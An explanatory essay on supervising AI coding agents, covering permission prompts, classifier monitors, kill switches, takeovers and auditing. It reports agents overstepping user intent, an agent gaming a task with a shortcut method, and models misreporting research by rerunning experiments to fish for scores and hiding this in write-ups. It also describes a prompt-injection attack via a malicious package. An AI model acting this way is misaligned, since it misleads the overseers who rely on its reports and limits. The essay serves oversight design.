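The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It thought this design would suit a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days the Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots also shot down a second friendly aircraft, killing one more person. The two friendly aircraft made up 18% of the eleven engagements, the rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives. Because friendly flights far outnumbered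 enemy missiles, even a low error rate could produce many false alarms. Someone reviewing flags from a monitoring program faces the same problem, since harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which it said would require new software, displays and training. Requiring operators to press an extra button before firing would have changed little by itself. Whether a person must authorize lethal force is a separate question about authority.

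If the Tornado had been a missile, hesitating could have killed the Patriot crew, but an engineer who makes a software agent wait usually loses a few minutes of work. Most companies can therefore give approvers time to decide, if they are willing to let the agent sit idle.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

The usual problem with software permission prompts is that there are too many of them. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that approvals defeat the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In their survey, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading closely what they approve.

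*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help, since the share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. These are self-reports, and Wu and colleagues treat the associations as exploratory.

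Approving quickly can be sensible when nearly every command is harmless, as long as people still notice the one that isn't. Anthropic tested whether they do with 1,053 paid testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

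Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a program that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those it judges too risky. Anthropic's published totals are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
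| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier stopped 89% of the commands, and the testers stopped 13.6%. They stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. That 5% is only slightly above the 3% of all permission prompts that ordinary users of Claude Code reject.

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). If the errors had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people too, which weakens the case for keeping a person as this kind of backup.

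#### How far to trust the experiment

Each tester saw one planted command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to plant the command. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, some of the decline from 17% to 5% comes from differences between testers rather than fatigue.

The setting was also artificial, since the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, so people may well be more careful on a live system. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, both of which should have made the task easier. Anthropic also doesn't report the testers' false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate their d′.

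Anthropic was studying its own product and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default, but only an enormous bias could explain the gap between 14% and 89%. The exact percentages may not carry over to an engineer approving changes to a payment system. The main finding, that people who answer a stream of one-line prompts miss most of the dangerous ones, fits what else is known about how people respond to rare signals and usually reliable machines.

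Claude Code's auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026, and by November 12 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users now approve individual actions mainly when they choose to, or when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. The model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

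Users chose whether to turn on auto mode, so the two groups may have differed in the work they did. People who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on live systems, where a mistake does more damage. Alternatively, people may have turned auto mode on for longer and riskier jobs. The label "manual" is also imprecise, because half of users have rules that let some commands skip the prompt.

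A further problem is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions are flagged. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions of each kind, and serious harm occurs in six of each. If the safety systems flag 100 of the manual sessions, the share is 6%. If they flag 250 of the auto mode sessions, perhaps because they also pick up attempts that the classifier blocked, the share is 2.4%. These shares are almost exactly the reported figures, even though the two modes are equally safe in this example. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions behind either percentage. The production data is therefore compatible with the experiment but adds much less evidence than the twofold difference suggests.

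### What no approver can see

The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about the security of AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he objected that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and he wanted more independent confirmation that Anthropic had dealt with it.

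Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this, and none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no extra safeguards, so the test is better evidence that the models resist attacks than that the classifier stops them. Willison describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests. The download tool is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. He could not see how any version of auto mode would stop this.

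A person reading the prompt would not judge the command any better, because it looks like ordinary preparation. Willison would rather limit what an agent can access, so that even an approved action cannot do much harm. For the payment upgrade, the agent could work on a copy of the database with invented customers, which would leave an attacker nothing worth stealing. The engineer would then have no prompts to answer about that data.

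People might help with the classifier's other misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In these misses, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, for example by treating a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history. The classifier has to guess what the user meant, but the user knows, so a prompt could warn them that "this will erase two colleagues' work" and ask whether they intended that.

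### Giving a person the last word

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also typically fell short on tasks that involved making a decision, such as authorization. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI in them is far behind today's. As AI improves, adding a person will presumably make the result worse for more decisions.

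A newer experiment shows how this can happen with permission prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. In one version, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the tasks.

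If the model had blocked the ten actions it left to participants, it would have stopped every excessive action, along with three of the eleven necessary ones. Participants completed 97% of the necessary actions but also approved 46% of the excessive ones. People who reviewed all 18 actions approved 40% of the excessive ones, so removing eight harmless prompts did not make participants visibly stricter.

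Some of these approvals may not be errors. A participant might have wanted a lounge pass, especially when spending imaginary money, and a user is entitled to extend a task. Yan separates whether the user wanted an action from whether the task called for it. Reading someone's messages to plan a trip is harder to explain as a preference, but participants in this version still approved it 43% of the time.

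Yan also let people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions. Choosing "ask" is less cautious than it feels, because it postpones the decision until the person is busier and the assistant has a specific proposal.

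### Approvals worth a person's attention

Salerno and colleagues found that people already sort requests by risk, with 77% of those surveyed saying they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of the developers they surveyed wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. The company can do most of this sorting before the job starts, based on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it.

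| Action in the payment upgrade | If it goes wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code and test logs | Nothing changes | Allow |
| Editing code in the project | The version history restores it | Allow, and audit later |
| Changing the live refunds table | A backup restores the rows, but not money already sent | A person approves, after a trial run |
| Sending customer records outside the company | Nobody can get them back | Block |

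An action's place in the table can change. If the agent makes a backup first and holds outgoing payments for an hour, the change to the refunds table becomes mostly reversible and may no longer need a person's approval. These safeguards often take less effort than another approval, and they work even when the approver isn't paying attention.

The remaining approvals have to be few. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a tool that an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built before auto mode existed. The tool approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. For an agent that takes 500 actions a day, the other 10% would still be 50 prompts. After 50 prompts, the testers in Anthropic's experiment were stopping one in twenty dangerous commands.

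Approvers need evidence to judge by as well as fewer prompts, since testers who met the dangerous command early still approved it about 83% of the time. For the refunds table, the engineer could receive the results of a trial run on a copy: 900 rows changed, the total owed to customers unchanged, and ten sample refunds to inspect. These figures should come from the database, not from the agent's description of its work. Otherwise the engineer, like the Patriot crew, would be confirming the machine's own account. If a monitoring program cannot establish where some data came from, Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the case to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

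Asking the engineer to review fewer actions also leaves more time for each. Suppose the upgrade involves 400 actions. Answering a bare prompt for each, at 16 seconds, takes about an hour and three quarters. If only six reach the engineer, they can spend ten minutes on each, long enough to open the script, and finish in an hour. None of these experiments tested people under such good conditions, so it is only a guess that they would do much better. Even with the best prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved a quarter of the harmful requests.

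Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. This seems at odds with an experiment in which people caught 14% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if users review actions more slowly than they would when clicking through prompts, and if their review adds to the classifier's check.

The two checks stop far more commands if either one can block a command on its own. In Anthropic's experiment, that arrangement would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands. If a tester's approval could overrule the classifier, only 143 would have been stopped, though a warning from the classifier might have changed some testers' minds. Somebody must still be able to overrule the classifier, because it will sometimes block a change that the company needs. For its most serious category, sending code or secrets outside,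 Anthropic accepts no approval within auto mode. The user has to leave the mode or run the command personally, which is hard to do by reflex.

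## Stopping the agent and taking over

An action can go wrong even after someone has carefully approved it. Suppose the change to the refunds table looked fine in the trial run, but an hour into the release, refunds are failing. The engineer now has to stop the agent and take over.

Stopping the agent requires less knowledge than taking over its work. To stop it, the engineer needs a working switch and a reason to use it, but doesn't need to know why refunds are failing. To take over, they need to know what the agent has already done and how to do the rest. Anyone on duty could stop the release if they had a rule for when to do it, but perhaps only two people in the company could complete it by hand.

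### A working switch and a reason to use it

An agent that can edit its own limits may also be able to disable its off switch, so the switch must be out of its reach. The switch must also stop everything the agent has started. If the agent has launched ten helpers, scheduled a job for midnight and queued 300 refunds, closing its window may stop none of them. Revoking its passwords is more reliable because anything still running can no longer change the database, but refunds that have already reached the bank will still go out.

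The engineer can decide to stop while knowing very little. Let p be the probability that something is seriously wrong, L the loss that stopping now would prevent, and C the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If a needless pause costs $1,000 and another half hour of failed refunds costs $20,000, the engineer should stop once p exceeds 5%. In the earlier example, 6 of the last 200 refunds failed, compared with the usual 1 in 200. Chance alone would produce that many failures less than once in a thousand batches. The cause might be a bank rather than the new code, but even a 25% chance that the code is at fault is well above 5%, so the engineer should stop first and look for the cause afterward.

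When Knight Capital's trading system malfunctioned on the morning of August 1, 2012, staff looked for the cause before stopping the system. The firm handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. According to the US market regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), a technician had copied new trading software to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting on the new orders activated it. The old code no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

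Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing connected that limit to the flow of orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit or an alarm.

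The technology team then tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too. Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it behaved abnormally, and the SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

The SEC's account (2013) comes from a settlement in which Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The account does not say whether anyone proposed disconnecting early on. The staff also didn't know they were losing $10 million a minute, because their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy. People in that position can't estimate L, so the company has to choose a stopping point in advance. For the payment upgrade, the rule could be that if more than 2% of the last 200 refunds fail,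 software withdraws the agent's access and anyone on duty may do the same without asking permission. Restarting should require more seniority than stopping, because whoever restarts the agent has to know the fault is gone.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

Taking over is difficult even for people who can do the work, because they may have lost track of it. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with a navigation task in which participants chose between courses of action. Some made every decision themselves. Others used an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach recommendations. Its role ranged from giving advice to making the decisions while the participant watched. The system then failed, and participants had to decide without it.

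After the automation failed, people who had worked with it took longer to decide than people who had worked manually. People with lower situation awareness were slower. Participants who had worked under full automation knew the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness probably fell because participants had shifted from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information.

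An engineer could therefore read every line of the agent's log and still not know why it split the refunds table in two. A better log might help, but the National Academies committee noted that making a system easier to understand is useful only once someone is paying attention to it. The committee also described an "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation leaves its supervisors less aware of what is happening and less able to take over. The laboratory evidence comes from one task, and given the dispute over trained nuclear crews, the effect may not be the same everywhere.

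### How long a takeover takes

Researchers have timed takeovers most often in automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Across all the experimental conditions, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or hazard, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

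Some of the studies compared two conditions directly:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |

Drivers who have more time use it, for example to check the mirrors and sit up properly, so a slow takeover may be a careful one. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. A more recent review of 51 studies found that alerts shortened takeover times by about 65%, far more than in the comparisons Zhang and colleagues collected. It also linked heavier traffic to faster takeovers, whereas Zhang and colleagues had linked it to slower ones. The size of these effects seems to depend a lot on the experiment.

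Neither review shows how much warning is safe. Nearly all the studies in the older one used simulators, and the averages left out drivers who never responded. Crashes are likely to involve unusually slow drivers, such as someone who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues also measured how soon drivers responded but did not assess how well they drove afterward. Pressing the brake is closer to stopping than to taking over. For the engineer, the equivalent measure would be the time until they typed a first command, which could be the wrong one.

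### Air France 447

On the night of June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot. The captain was resting and two copilots were in the cockpit. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. One copilot announced within moments that he had the controls, which was a fast takeover by the measure used in the driving studies.

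He pulled the nose up much too sharply for that altitude. The airplane climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, which meant the wings were close to losing lift. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but he kept raising it. The airplane hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

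The original fault had lasted about a minute at most, and the engines worked throughout. The crew never understood that they had lost only their speed readings, or that the airplane was stalling. The cockpit displayed no message that the speeds disagreed. The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the stall continued, because the measured speed was so low that the computer rejected the data used to trigger the warning. When the copilot briefly lowered the nose, which was correct, the data became valid and the warning started again.

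The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. He hadn't seen the climb, and BEA thought he could hardly have diagnosed the problem without questioning them, which there was no time to do. An engineer who gets a call at 3 a.m. about a failing release is in a similar position. A list of what the agent changed, in order, and what people have done since is much more useful to them than "Refunds are broken and we've tried everything."

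The out-of-the-loop problem only partly explains the crash. BEA considered the crew's surprise normal, and also blamed confusing warnings, poor coordination and gaps in training. Neither copilot had trained in flying manually at high altitude, and loss of manual skill may also have contributed. Other crews who had earlier lost airspeed readings during cruise had not used the emergency procedure either. BEA faulted the safety model for assuming that a crew would first control the airplane and then quickly diagnose the failure. In this crash, the crew's failure to control the airplane made it impossible to diagnose the problem.

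### When users interrupt agents

People often interrupt the AI agents they use, usually with much less at stake. Anthropic's February 2026 study compared Claude Code users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions with those who had completed 750. The more experienced users auto-approved actions in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for the newer users, and they also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. The median turn was about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes, long enough for the user to lose track of the work.

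Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop checking every action and instead monitor the agent and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures could also reflect a change in habits without better supervision. Someone who approves each action can redirect Claude by refusing one. Once they turn on auto-approval, they have to interrupt Claude instead. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the product's default settings pushed new users toward approving each action.

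The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, and they may have supervised agents differently from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out averaged about five a day.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind about the requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but most of these reasons are about steering the work, and very few of the interruptions look like emergency takeovers.

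The number of interruptions is a poor measure of supervision. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, but Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so staff may have needed to intervene less. To find out whether experience improves supervision, a company could give new and experienced users the same tasks, have the agent make a known mistake partway through, and record who stops it and how soon. It would also need to count how often each group interrupts an agent that is working correctly.

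Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. On complex tasks it did this more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Answering such a question is easier for the user than suddenly taking over, because the question comes with some context and the agent keeps the rest of the work. But the agent has to recognize that it needs help, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

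These figures date from before Anthropic replaced approval of each action with an automated check as the default. New users now start out working more like experienced users did, but without having spent weeks watching what the agent does.

### Avoiding a sudden takeover

The engineer won't have to take over in a hurry if the agent can stop safely. A safe stopping state is one in which nothing gets worse while people work out what to do. To find out whether a job has one, a company can ask what would happen at each stage if the agent stopped and nobody arrived for an hour.

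| Stage of the payment upgrade | If the agent stops for an hour | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code | Customers notice nothing | None needed |
| New version running for 1% of customers | Some refunds fail | Return automatically to the old version |
| Changing the live refunds table | Half the rows may be in the new format | Have the database apply all the changes or none |
| Paying 300 pending refunds | Some customers have their money and others don't | Record each payment, and have an engineer present |

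The second and third safeguards undo a change, which is often easier than understanding the fault. But undoing a change can cause damage, as it did when Knight removed its new code. The old version of the payment software may not be able to read rows that the new version has written, so the engineer should practice restoring the old version on a copy before the release.

Some agent actions, such as sending an email to a customer, can't be undone. Anthropic estimated from a sample of nearly a million agent actions that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an upgrade with 400 actions would include about three. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification and averages over very different jobs, but it suggests that a company could often have a person present for every irreversible action.

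#### Handing over in stages

If a person has to take over, the agent can prepare them while it is still working. It could announce an hour ahead that it will need someone for the pending refunds, summarize what it has changed, and have the engineer process the first ten refunds while it checks them. The engineer would then have done some of the work before taking charge. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite associated longer warnings with takeovers that were slower but better. This preparation only works for problems the agent can predict. In 2022, the National Academies committee was still asking for methods to help people quickly regain awareness after unexpected failures.

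#### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies can get help from people without handing over the driving. When a Waymo car can't reliably determine something, such as whether a road is closed, it can send a question and camera views to a remote assistant, who answers or suggests a path. The car continues to steer and brake, and it can reject the suggestion. Waymo compares this to phoning a friend. In remote driving, by contrast, a person operates the vehicle from a distance and must react to whatever happens on the road.

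Because the assistants only answer questions, a small number can support many cars. Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half the assistants worked in the Philippines.

This ratio depends on the cars not all needing help at once. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars asks one question every two hours and each answer takes a minute. On average, 25 assistants will be busy. If the cars ask three times as often, the work requires 75 assistants, so 70 can't keep up and the queue grows. Something like this happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation that responses fell behind. Some cars waited in the road and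 added to the congestion.

Assistants can also give wrong answers. In January 2026, according to a preliminary NTSB report, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The car had been right to stop, and, as with permission prompts, letting a person override the machine's caution made the result worse.

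A company running many software agents could use the same arrangement. An agent that finds a refund in an unfamiliar currency could ask about that refund and continue with the others. The company should plan for the payment provider failing and 200 agents asking for help within a minute. If nobody answers, each agent should have a safe way to wait and should not treat silence as approval.

### When no safe stopping state exists

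For some work, stopping is itself dangerous. An airplane in cruise can't stop while its crew works out the problem. A trading firm can disconnect from the market, but it still holds whatever it has bought. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Stopping the orders kept these positions from growing, but someone still had to close them while prices kept moving.

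If the work allows it, the best remedy is to create points where the agent can stop safely. The company could split the 300 refunds into batches of ten and confirm each batch with the bank before starting the next. Stopping the agent after any batch would then leave at most ten payments in doubt.

Where that is impossible, the system needs a simple fallback that keeps it stable while people work out what is wrong. Pilots who lose their airspeed readings, for example, are supposed to set a known pitch and thrust, which keeps the airplane flying even if they don't know what failed. A trading firm could have a separate program that only reduces positions, gradually and within fixed limits. The fallback should not depend on the component that has failed, and people have to practice switching to it.

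If there is no fallback either, someone has to be ready at all times to take over. That person should do part of the work, since someone who only watches is likely to be slow to step in when needed. This is expensive because the agent saves much less of that person's time. A company that won't pay for this shouldn't give the agent that part of the job.

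## Auditing work after it is done

Suppose nobody had to take over the payment upgrade. The agent finishes on schedule, the tests pass, and the agent reports success. The engineer still needs a post-hoc audit to find out whether the work is right. An auditor has some advantages over a person who follows the log or answers permission prompts. No agent is waiting for a decision, the whole record is available, and some of the consequences have already appeared in customers' accounts.

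### From the record to a repair

An audit depends on what the company recorded while the agent worked. For the upgrade, a useful record would include the instructions, the version of the model, every command and its result, each file before and after the change, and the name of anyone who approved something. The software that runs the agent should store this record where the agent can't edit it.

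Even a complete record can be hard to use. Passi and Singh describe a study in which a team of five agents had to name which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. In other systems, the record is also scattered across plans, tool calls and the agent's memory. The agent's own explanation of its work may be unreliable. A script that repeats the work from the original data is much more useful, because the auditor can run it.

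The auditor then chooses which jobs to examine. A company might audit every job that changed live payments, every job that its monitoring program flagged, and a random sample of the rest. The first two groups cover only risks that somebody thought of, and the random sample shows how often ordinary jobs go wrong.

Next, the auditor needs something to compare the work with, and it should come from outside that work. For refunds, this could be the bank's records. For the upgrade as a whole, it could be the aim and limits that the engineer wrote down before the agent started. On a difficult job, a colleague could redo one part without seeing the agent's answer. Tests that the agent wrote are a weak comparison because they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Even so, Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers treating passing tests as a guarantee.

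Suppose the audit finds that the new software rounded a yen refund incorrectly. Besides correcting that refund, the company should check other yen refunds, add a yen refund to the tests, put a rule about currencies in the agent's instructions, and check yen refunds again a month later. Otherwise the next audit will probably find the same error.

### A right answer from the wrong method

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents, including Claude Code and Codex, perform ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had data from videos of fruit flies walking while a light switched on and off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file, and its numbers were within the laboratory's tolerance.

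The team found the problem only when they reviewed how the agent had reached those numbers. It had picked one fly with a lot of labeled data to represent the whole group. By chance, the fly's speeds were close to the true average. Passi and Singh describe the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Such a shortcut could often pass. Suppose nine flies speed up by 2 millimeters per second when the light is on and a tenth slows down by 8. The true average change is an increase of 1. If the tolerance is also 1, an agent that reports the change in one fly picked at random will pass nine times out of ten and otherwise wrongly report that light makes flies slow down.

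In another of the laboratory's tasks, the agent has to label when a fly's leg is on the ground and when it is in the air, but only while the fly is walking, so it must combine leg positions with a separate file that marks the walking periods. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If the agent moves data between the two without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible. Ryo, the lead researcher, said the shift sometimes happens.

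Ryo usually checks by plotting the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. That catches large mistakes but can miss a one-frame shift. Reading the log might not help much either, because each step looks ordinary. The auditor would probably do better to compare a few labels with the video.

When auditing a method, it is better to list the conditions that any acceptable method has to meet, such as including every fly, than to insist on the usual method. An auditor who objects to every unfamiliar method will raise a lot of false alarms. Ryo preferred a simple speed threshold for deciding whether a leg was moving, because he could see it on the graph, but he accepted that a trained classifier could be just as valid.

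In the payment upgrade, the agent might compare the total of all refunds with the bank's total and report success because they match. If one customer received $40 too much and another $40 too little, the totals would still match. For other jobs, checking the output is enough. An auditor can confirm that a list of addresses is in alphabetical order without examining how the agent sorted it, as long as the agent changed nothing else.

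### How many jobs to audit

If a share p of jobs is wrong and the auditor picks n jobs at random from a very large number, the chance that all n are fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one wrong job, the auditor needs

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When 1% of jobs are wrong, the formula gives 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 audits. This assumes the auditor recognizes every error. An auditor who notices only half of them needs 598, the same number a perfect auditor would need if 0.5% of jobs were wrong.

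| Share of jobs that are wrong | Audits needed if the auditor notices every error | If the auditor notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the number of randomly chosen jobs to audit is roughly 3 divided by the error rate, assuming the auditor recognizes every error. If 0.5% of jobs are wrong, the exact number is 598, which takes one person more than seven working weeks at half an hour each. Companies with fewer jobs need somewhat fewer audits. If four of 400 jobs are wrong, the auditor needs to check 211, while the approximation gives 300.

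If an auditor who catches every error finds none in 299 randomly chosen jobs, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its jobs are wrong. If the auditor catches only half the errors, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 2% are wrong.

Sorting jobs by kind first greatly reduces the number of audits needed. If 5% of the jobs that change the refunds table are wrong, auditing 59 of those jobs at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the auditing time on the risky kinds of job and check a smaller random sample of the rest.

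An agent's errors also tend to cluster, because the same model can repeat a misunderstanding in every job of a certain kind. The formula still works if the audited jobs are chosen at random and not, for example, all taken from one day. Clustering even helps auditors, because after finding one faulty yen refund, they can check the others for the same mistake.

### Testing the auditor with planted errors

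The table shows that the number of audits depends heavily on how many errors the auditor notices. As with monitoring, a company can measure this by planting errors.

Airports do this routinely. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage, then shows the screener whether they caught each one. In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined whether these results could measure how well an individual screener performs. They recommended pooling results over many images and using a large, representative collection of threats.

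Undercover tests can produce much worse results. The 95% miss rate for baggage screeners comes from tests that ABC News reported in 2015, in which investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. These tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers, so they don't measure how well people read X-ray images. Inspectors can also hide things in ways that screeners have never practiced on, so a company should plant some unfamiliar errors too.

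Suppose a company plants 20 errors in copies of finished jobs, and an auditor finds 12 of them. The best estimate is that the auditor notices 60% of errors, but with only 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Hofer and Schwaninger's advice to pool results applies here too.

Planted errors also allow a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If the same auditor caught 60% of the planted errors and found six real ones in those jobs, the jobs contained about ten real errors, so about four are still undiscovered. The estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. Copying the planted errors from past failures should make them more realistic. The company should also count how often the auditor rejects sound work.

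### Finding what the report leaves out

Research by AI agents is a test of auditing because a result can look impressive and mean very little. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on specialized chips to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch AI compared their inventions with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

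Both models reported better results than their methods justified. When they made little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. The effect can be large. If a useless method's scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points.

Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measurements. Sol's write-up didn't mention them. Both write-ups also went into detail about mechanisms that contributed little, and barely acknowledged the existing work the methods came from. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. Someone who checked each sentence for accuracy could therefore have approved them. Epoch AI's researchers had to check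 every result themselves, which removes much of the benefit of having an agent do the research.

Once people have discovered this trick, a program can check for it by counting the runs behind each reported score. This is a good use of an audit finding, though the next trick may be different.

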